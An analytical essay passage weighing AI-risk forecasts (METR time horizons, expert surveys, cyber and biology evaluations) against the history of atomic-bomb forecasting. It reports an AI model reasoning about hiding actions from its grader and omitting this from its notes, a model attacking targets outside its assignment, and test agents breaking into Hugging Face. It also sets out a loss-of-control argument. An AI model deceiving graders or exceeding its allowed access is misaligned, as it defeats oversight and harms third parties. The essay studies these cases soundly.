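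That proviso is the weak point. The 1940 conclusion held for any critical mass in kilograms, and physicists had a rough limit on the main unknown. No comparable limit applies to the growth of time horizons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model in which each doubling of the time horizon can be easier or harder than the last. According to the METR note of January 2026, changing that setting alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI system that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

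A critical mass is also a physical threshold, whereas no theory connects a 167-hour horizon to any particular dangerous capability. METR's author doubts that anyone can say much about what such a horizon would mean. Human projects that last months usually involve other people, but METR's tasks at that time did not.

### Asking people

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing a benchmark, because respondents can consider anything they think relevant. But the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when every occupation could be fully automated. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should not be much later than the first, but the respondents' combined forecasts put it 69 years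 later.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. The report's dates in the table below assume that this happens. A forecaster who held the median view on both the probability and the date would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%.

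Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, had separate questions about a "weakly general" system and a general one. Toby Ord prefers to ask about "transformative" AI, which he describes as AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science. His 80% interval for its arrival runs from about three years to more than a century.

| Forecaster | Event | Central date |
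|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| FRI experts, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
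| Ord, July 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |

Some of the spread in forecast dates comes from different definitions and some from real disagreement, and the two are hard to separate. FRI's definition is demanding, so it should produce later dates than a question about weakly general AI, even if the same people answered both.

The most alarming recent forecasts followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports an estimate that greater use of AI in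 research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

Within weeks, several prominent forecasters had changed their minds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or the government would be overthrown. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

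These forecasts all respond to the same report, so they don't independently confirm one another. Outsiders can't check the report properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz is very worried himself but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at under 50%, and he warns against plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

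### Misses in both directions

Forecasting panels have often expected AI to take longer to reach benchmarks than it did. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. FRI wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

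Forecasters close to the field have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He also recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. By the end of that year it had moved its dates for automated coding into the early 2030s, though in November 2026 Kokotajlo moved closer to 2027 again. Naam points out that a chart in the original forecast showed AI systems completing tasks that take people months by late 2026, whereas METR's update puts them at tasks that take about a week. Yet Mowshowitz considers the speed-up of research at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. How accurate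 the scenario was overall therefore depends on whether task length or research speed-up matters more.

### The sceptics and the replies to them

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that they are too unreliable to count as generally intelligent, however impressive their best results. Success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. A METR author concedes that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than METR's entire set contained in January 2026.

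METR replies that the 80% horizon has followed much the same trend as the 50% horizon, so greater reliability should still arrive, but later. For Opus 4.6, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds 3.4 doublings to the wait for AI that can do tasks that take a person a working month. That is about ten months on the fast trend and almost two years on the slow one. Nobody has shown that the same pattern holds at 99%. But some harmful uses don't need that much reliability, because a hacker who fails can often try again.

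Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, denies that language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence, the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. He thinks that a system needs an internal model of how the physical world works, and that it can't get one from text alone. If he is right, a smooth trend in programming is weak evidence about intelligence in general, and the rapid progress on METR's charts may not lead to human-level intelligence.

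Some of METR's own results support him. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and the METR note gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The November update also included tests of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but they have no equally easy way to teach it which research questions are worth asking.

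The usual reply to LeCun is that AI is also improving in the domains where it is weaker. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential growth in several of them, with doubling times of about two to six months. At that pace, a hundredfold gap would close in one to three and a half years if the stronger domain didn't improve. LeCun could still be right, because the weaker trends could level off before they reach human performance. But his claim is about human-level intelligence, and an AI system that is very bad at making coffee could still be dangerously good at hacking.

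Naam's objection is the hardest to answer, because it uses data from AI companies' own work. He calculates that AI systems reach 80% success only on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR horizons estimated from Epoch's index are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. An expert who knows a project works faster than a newcomer, so METR had expected some gap, but only up to about tenfold.

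A gap of that size would by itself take only about five doublings to close, or about a year and a half at METR's latest pace. Naam accepts this arithmetic, but his more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If he is right, the feedback loop is weaker than the benchmarks suggest, since research at AI companies consists of the kind of work in which he finds slow progress.

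OpenAI's data allow a more optimistic view of the pace of progress. *Research acceleration*, its November update, estimates that between March and October agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. October's agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than March's had on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents could complete about a quarter to a third of the time more than doubled in seven months. Naam could still be right about an 80% success rate, because a model can improve quickly on hard tasks while still failing at some easy ones. Success also varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code for running finished models.

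### What a trend line lacks

A physicist who doubted a calculated critical mass could say which input was wrong, because nuclear theory explained how the inputs determined the outcome. METR's trend has only one input, a model's release date. Money, computing power, data and researchers, rather than time itself, make AI systems more capable, so the trend's slope will change if any of these four grows faster or slower than before.

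Scaling laws relate the computing power and data used to train a language model to how accurately it predicts text. They don't show which abilities a given accuracy will bring, so they aren't enough to predict a dangerous capability.

The same data can support opposite forecasts, depending on what is driving the trend. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI-assisted research, which could speed up progress further as the AI improves. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. If inputs are the main cause, the acceleration may not last, because spending can't keep growing faster for long. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued that progress should slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies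 had been raising the share of their computing budgets that went to reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding successful attempts), and a share that was already large would have less room to grow. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

Premise 3 of the objection is therefore right that no one can derive the date of a dangerous AI capability from established theory. But no one could derive the date of the atomic bomb from physics either. The official forecast for the bomb slipped by about nineteen months, which is more than the thirteen or fourteen months between the dates when the fastest and slowest AI trends reach a working month. This comparison understates the uncertainty in AI forecasts, because the trends could all be wrong together. Still, the difference in how well the dates can be forecast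 is much smaller than critics suggest.

The two cases differ more in how a forecaster can reduce the uncertainty. In 1941 the National Academy of Sciences committee knew which measurement would settle its main unknown. METR can write longer tasks and time more people on them, which would improve its estimate of when an AI system will complete a month of programming work but would not show what else that system could do.

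## Judging whether an AI capability is dangerous

Physicists disagreed about how much of an atomic bomb's energy would go into the blast, but they could roughly estimate the damage to a city once they knew the total energy released. Nobody can predict the harm an AI system will cause as directly from its abilities. The harm from a model that can break into computer networks depends on whether anyone runs it, who has access to it, which requests it refuses, how well its targets defend themselves, and whether it follows its operators' instructions. Zaidi and Dafoe's point about the discernibility of risks covers only part of this difficulty, because officials can picture a cyber attack without knowing whether a given model could carry one out against a given hospital.

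The evidence is much stronger for some dangers than for others. Tests and real incidents have shown that AI agents can attack computer systems. Researchers have tested part of the claim that AI could help people make biological weapons. The case for a catastrophic loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them, is still mainly theoretical.

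### Attacks on computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Until April 2025, no model could solve its expert-level puzzles, each of which tests a single skill. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved them in 73% of its attempts. AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

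AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. This version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. But one success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack. In this respect, AI evaluators are better placed than the MAUD Committee, which could not test the principle of the bomb on a small scale.

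Even so, experts disagreed about how capable Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* says this was partly because two versions had the same name. Some people were judging an early version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while others had seen results from the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected users.

The simulations were easier than real attacks because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside them. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so it would probably have done better with a higher limit. These limitations bias the result in opposite directions, and the tests can't show which matters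 more.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The target was a real company's systems rather than an artificial test, but the attack doesn't show how the agents would fare against a well-defended bank or power grid.

Better hacking tools don't always make the world less safe, because defenders can use them too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding some software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of defence, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems than attackers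 do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers bringing down major websites, and that AI now puts schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. The balance between attack and defence could therefore differ from one target to the next, even when every attacker has the same model.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work that worries biosecurity experts. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind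 and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks:

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Hardly anyone succeeded, with or without the models, and the group that had the models did slightly worse. Both the researchers and the forecasters had expected the models to more than double the success rate. The models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so anyone who judged the danger from those tests alone would probably have overestimated how much the models helped.

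The models may still have helped. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with the models grew cells successfully more often (69% against 55%) and did so about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They hadn't originally planned this analysis, and the range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

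How people used the models may explain some of the gap between results on the written tests and results in the laboratory. Beginners often can't tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. Participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial leaves out some things that would make an attack harder and others that would make it easier. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into a complete project. But the models date from mid-2025, and a trained biologist might get far more out of a model than a beginner. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

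In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The finding about well-resourced attackers is compatible with the trial, because it concerns organisations with money and experts rather than beginners. Kapoor and Narayanan stress the practical obstacles any attacker still faces, such as obtaining materials and equipment, and recommend strengthening them, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology products. However, *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to an earlier essay of theirs, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk.

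### What developers mean by a threshold

CB-2 is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in the published safety policies of nine of twelve companies. Developers start from a "threat model", a plausible account of how an AI system could lead to a catastrophe, and work out which abilities the system would need.

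OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development.

These definitions require judgments that experiments cannot settle. In biology, for example, a model counts as High if it gives beginners "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The control group in the trial had roughly those tools, because it had the internet but no language models. The models of mid-2025 may already have been close to the threshold if making success 1.4 times as likely is meaningful, but probably were not if only a tripling counts. Identifying a critical mass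 requires no such judgment, because a piece of uranium either sustains a chain reaction or does not.

On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level. This meant that OpenAI could not show that the model was below that level. To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer needs a test that any model with that ability would pass, and the model being tested must fail it. If the model passes, the developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe, but the pass does not prove that the model is dangerous.

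Suppose that evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Every dangerous model would pass their test, but so would half of the harmless ones. If the model fails, they can rule out the danger. If it passes, the probability becomes

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

The developer can say that it cannot rule out the danger whether the probability is 18% or 90%. The National Academy of Sciences committee made a much stronger claim in 1941, that enough uranium-235 would almost certainly explode.

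A model's failure on a test for a dangerous capability is reassuring only if the evaluators brought out everything the model could do. Seven of the twelve policies METR reviewed include an intention to test models this way.

On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber attack. This is a firmer statement than "cannot rule out", but OpenAI made the classification under its own rules, so outsiders need the evidence behind it to judge how much danger it implies. Developers can also apply a classification without being sure it fits, as OpenAI did in February when it treated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cyber as a precaution.

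### The argument for loss of control

The theoretical case for a catastrophic loss of control has many versions, including the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Most of them rely on something like these steps:

1. Developers will build AI systems that are much better than people at planning, hacking, persuasion and AI research.
2. Developers cannot reliably make such a system pursue the goals they intend, or check that it does.
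3. A system with other goals will usually have reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down, because both help with almost any goal.
4. Such a system will be able to defeat people's attempts to stop it.

Conclusion: people may permanently lose control of AI systems, with catastrophic results.

The observed misbehaviour is mostly relevant to step 2. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview reasoned about how to hide its actions from the system that graded it, and left this reasoning out of its written notes. Anthropic says that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions and that the final model behaves much better, though it may still sometimes deceive or act recklessly. So developers can reduce such behaviour, but it is harder to tell by how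 much if a model learns to hide its actions from its graders.

AISI's tests of Astra gave a more worrying result. According to The Next Web, the model carried out simulated attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for these runs, so the figures don't measure how often the released product would behave this way. They suggest that a more capable model isn't automatically better at staying within its limits.

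Step 3 has less support. METR judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. People who accept the argument can point out that the agents sought unauthorised access because it helped with their task, which is the pattern described in step 3. Sceptics can reply that seeking a better score is very different from seeking survival or power. Both readings fit METR's finding. The incident shows that agents can cause harm without ambitious goals, which makes step 3 less important for accidents of this size.

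Step 4 is the weakest because it depends on how powerful future systems will be compared with everything people can do to stop them. OpenAI's agents acted outside their permitted limits, but OpenAI moved to contain them once it found out, about a week after the attack. That delay is alarming, but the incident was not a full loss of control.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that the first step, AI improving itself in a loop that produces far more capable systems, will begin within two to ten years. It is a reply to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor think that high-stakes uses will spread slowly because mistakes have serious consequences, and that power, meaning the ability to change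 one's environment, is what matters rather than intelligence.

Self-driving cars have been cited as an example of a limit on how fast AI can develop. They took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn from accidents on public roads. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a system that learned as efficiently as a person would not need decades. It also sees no reason why AI should stop at the human level. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have found a fixed limit, but the lack of a known limit doesn't show that developers will get past the human level within ten years, or that the resulting system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

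### Can anyone put a probability on catastrophe?

A government might act on a theoretical danger, even without a demonstration, if it knew how probable the danger was. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can supply a usable estimate of that probability. They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by appealing to past cases, a theory, or personal judgment.

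An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing like human extinction from AI has ever happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think the extinction of animal species and the effects of the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it.

Scientists can judge the danger from asteroids using both observations and theory. They can estimate how often large impacts occur from records of thousands of small ones. They can also calculate, partly from nuclear test data, how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. In 1940, Frisch and Peierls also had a theory, which let them calculate a critical mass, although one of their inputs was badly wrong. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a society loses control of an AI system.

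That leaves judgment, and the judgments differ enormously. The same 2022 tournament in which forecasters underestimated AI at the Mathematical Olympiad also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants had months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts, because training in forecasting has improved predictions in fields such as geopolitics. But the AI experts came closer on the Olympiad question. One question isn't enough to tell which group is better, but it shows that training in forecasting doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about AI.

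A good track record on ordinary questions might not help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. It would take so many because the two differ only on very unlikely events, where the average difference in their scores is tiny compared with the random variation.

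Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. Overestimates of rare events are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But a forecaster who did well on 1,000 questions about rare floods and bank failures could still be badly wrong about AI, so there is still reason to doubt extinction forecasts, as they do.

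They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They admit there are reasons the estimates might be too low, but leave those aside because, in their view, advocates of restrictive policies bear the burden of proof.

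Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would be useful even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked whether governments should make sure that their policies would help if the risk were high.

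*AI as Normal Technology* has a related weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they describe what they see as the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. A median forecast can be correct even if there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, so it can't by itself show that catastrophe is too unlikely to matter.

By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were arguing more about the drawbacks of restrictions. The journalist Derek Thompson had discussed their claim that AI is a normal technology in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, he accepted much of their view of the economy but thought that dangers unknown even to AI developers justified extraordinary government action. They answered that governments could enforce limits on nuclear weapons because every bomb-maker needs scarce material such as enriched uranium, whereas rivals can match the best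 AI models within months. They concluded that restrictions on AI would have to keep getting harsher to work. They prefer to strengthen the defenses of likely targets, though they admit that the US government has done little of this so far.

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar takes a position between refusing to speculate and forecasting extinction. He defends reasoning about future AI as long as it is limited to possibilities that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now. By that standard, people can properly plan for attacks by slightly better hacking agents, but perhaps not for the behaviour of a superintelligence.

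The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may adopt measures that do not work, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. The dilemma is less severe for cyber attacks than for loss of control, because governments already have evidence about cyber attacks from tests and incidents.

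### The risk that physicists could calculate

The makers of the bomb also faced one possible catastrophe, and they could calculate whether it would happen. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist in Oppenheimer's group, noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything ever to occur on Earth. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea. If fusion released heat faster than the surroundings lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

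The group calculated further and concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. It had seemed dangerous only because Teller had made very pessimistic assumptions. But Ord points out that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and that the scientists had a strong motive to find that the bomb was safe to test.

Twelve years later, physicists at Los Alamos made a serious mistake in another calculation about fusion. The Castle Bravo bomb contained two isotopes of lithium, and they assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 contributed even more. According to Ord, the bomb released three times the predicted energy, and more than 1,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. He gives the prediction as 5 megatons, while Nielsen gives 6. The physicists had worked on this calculation for much longer than on the one about the atmosphere, and by then they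 knew more about fusion. They had left out a reaction that mattered, so checking their arithmetic would not have helped.

A calculated risk must therefore include the chance that the calculation itself is wrong:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that a calculation puts the chance of igniting the atmosphere at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the calculation is flawed, and that in this case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then

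P(disaster) = 10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This is eleven times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is flawed. Ord thinks the chance of a major error should be below 1% before people take a risk of this kind, and Castle Bravo makes him doubt that the wartime calculation met that standard.

German physicists apparently reached no firm conclusion about a similar danger. The armaments minister Albert Speer recalled asking Heisenberg whether physicists could be absolutely certain of keeping a chain reaction under control. By Speer's account, Heisenberg gave no final answer and could not rule out a catastrophe. His position was like OpenAI's in August 2026, except that he could use an established physical theory to look for the answer.

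In 2025 Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability that a highly advanced system would escape human control, The Guardian reported. He named this probability the "Compton constant" and hoped that agreement among several companies would create the political will for international safety rules. But an AI company could not calculate even the term for a sound analysis in the formula above, because nobody has a theory of loss of control. Several companies could easily agree on a number because they shared the same assumptions, just as everyone working on Castle Bravo could share the same mistake about lithium.

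Ord suggests two precautions that the wartime scientists could have taken without a reliable estimate of the risk. They could have asked one team to make the strongest possible case against going ahead, and a second team to study the problem independently and see whether it found the same reasons for thinking the test safe. AI developers could do both before they train or release a model, and could give the independent study to an outside body such as AISI, which has less to gain from finding that the model is safe.

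## Whether preparing early requires certainty

A government that cannot calculate a risk still has to decide how much to spend preparing for it. Under premise 4 of the objection, costly preparation is justified only when somebody knows as much about the danger as physicists knew about the bomb. Engineers planning flood defences don't require that much knowledge. They compare what a flood wall is likely to save with what it costs, and they build some walls that no flood ever reaches.

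### The break-even probability

The same comparison gives a rule for any danger. Preparing is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, r is the share of the loss that early action would prevent, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of acting. Suppose that L is 1,000 in some unit, r is 0.2 and C is 5. Preparing then pays whenever p is above

5 / (0.2 × 1,000) = 2.5%

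A government can reasonably prepare for something that will probably never happen. Suppose preparing costs 5 and would bring a benefit of 200 if the event occurred. At a probability of 10%, the expected benefit is 20, four times the cost, even though the money would be wasted nine times out of ten. Rabi made this point when Fermi called a 10% chance remote.

The rule does need some information about p. If we know only that p lies between 0.1% and 50%, the expected benefit lies between 0.2 and 100, and the cost of 5 falls inside that range. Averaging over the range gives an answer that depends on the weights. Someone who weights every value equally gets an average of about 25% and should prepare, while someone who puts 96% of the weight on 0.1% and 4% on 50% gets about 2.1% and should not. People who call for preparation therefore have to defend a lower bound on p, but they don't have to show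 that the danger is certain, or even likely. In this example, a good argument that p is at least 3% would be enough.

Forecasts of human extinction from AI show how much can depend on that bound. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a probability of 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%, so they would fall on opposite sides of the break-even probability. A realistic L for extinction would be far more than 1,000 times any unit used to measure a safety budget, which would lower the break-even probability. But if L grows without limit, the rule justifies spending any amount on any precaution, which is the fallacy Howard describes.

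The cost of acting matters as much as the probability. A measure that costs 0.1 instead of 5 breaks even at a probability of 0.05%. Tizard's odds of 100,000 to 1 against would justify spending only 0.002, which may still be enough for a meeting with the president of a mining company. People who disagree about whether the risk from AI is high enough to act on may agree about the risk but have different measures in mind.

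### When proof comes too late

Even when preparing passes this test, waiting might be better. If an experiment next year will show whether the danger is real, a government that waits saves the 5 units when it isn't. But waiting fails when preparation takes longer than the gap between the proof and the harm.

For the first use of the atomic bomb, that gap was the 21 days between the Trinity test and Hiroshima, far too short to set up the controls Bohr wanted. For an arms race, which was Bohr's main worry, the gap was more than four years, because the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 29 August 1949. That may have been long enough to build a system of control if the governments had agreed on one. The lead-time argument is therefore stronger for the first use of the bomb than for the arms race. On the arms race, Bohr relied more on his other reason for haste, that an offer made after the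 test would look like a threat.

Public policy on AI moves more slowly than the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared nine months after Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice in September 2024. The advice alone took that long, before anyone had drafted a law. Only about three months separated the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's network simulation, from the attack on Hugging Face. The two events involved different models and tasks, so they don't measure the gap exactly. They do suggest that a hospital that needs two years to replace its old software can't wait for proof, although a company that can switch off a model in an afternoon sometimes can.

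### Persuading other governments

A government can act alone on a probability of 10%, but a treaty needs the consent of governments that make their own estimates. Suppose five governments must agree, all face the losses and costs in the example, and four put p at 10% while the fifth puts it at 1%. The fifth government's expected benefit is 2 and its cost is 5, so it should refuse. It may also suspect that the others are exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

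Proof helps with both problems, but it does not guarantee agreement. Alex Wellerstein told Grace that support for international control was very common after the war, even among military men, and that people dropped the idea only when relations with the Soviet Union worsened. In September 1945 Vannevar Bush wrote to Truman that the choice was between a secret arms race and collaboration. He dismissed the worry that sharing scientific knowledge would mean giving up a weapon during negotiations, since the United States could not credibly threaten to use it and "there is no powder in the gun". The two governments failed to agree even though everyone knew by then what the bomb could do.

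Critics of the comparison with Bohr have a stronger case about treaties than about preparation in general. Uncertainty about AI is a modest obstacle to testing models or protecting hospitals, but a serious one to a treaty that requires a rival to give something up.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952

Five years after Bohr's appeal, many of the same people had to decide what to do about a weapon that nobody knew how to build. After the first Soviet atomic test, Edward Teller recommended faster work on the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", a thermonuclear weapon fuelled by deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to follow Teller's recommendation.

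On 30 October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that an imaginative and concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years. The committee also judged that theory could not settle whether a given design would work, that experiments short of a full test would add little, and that it might take many tests to find a workable design or establish that there was none.

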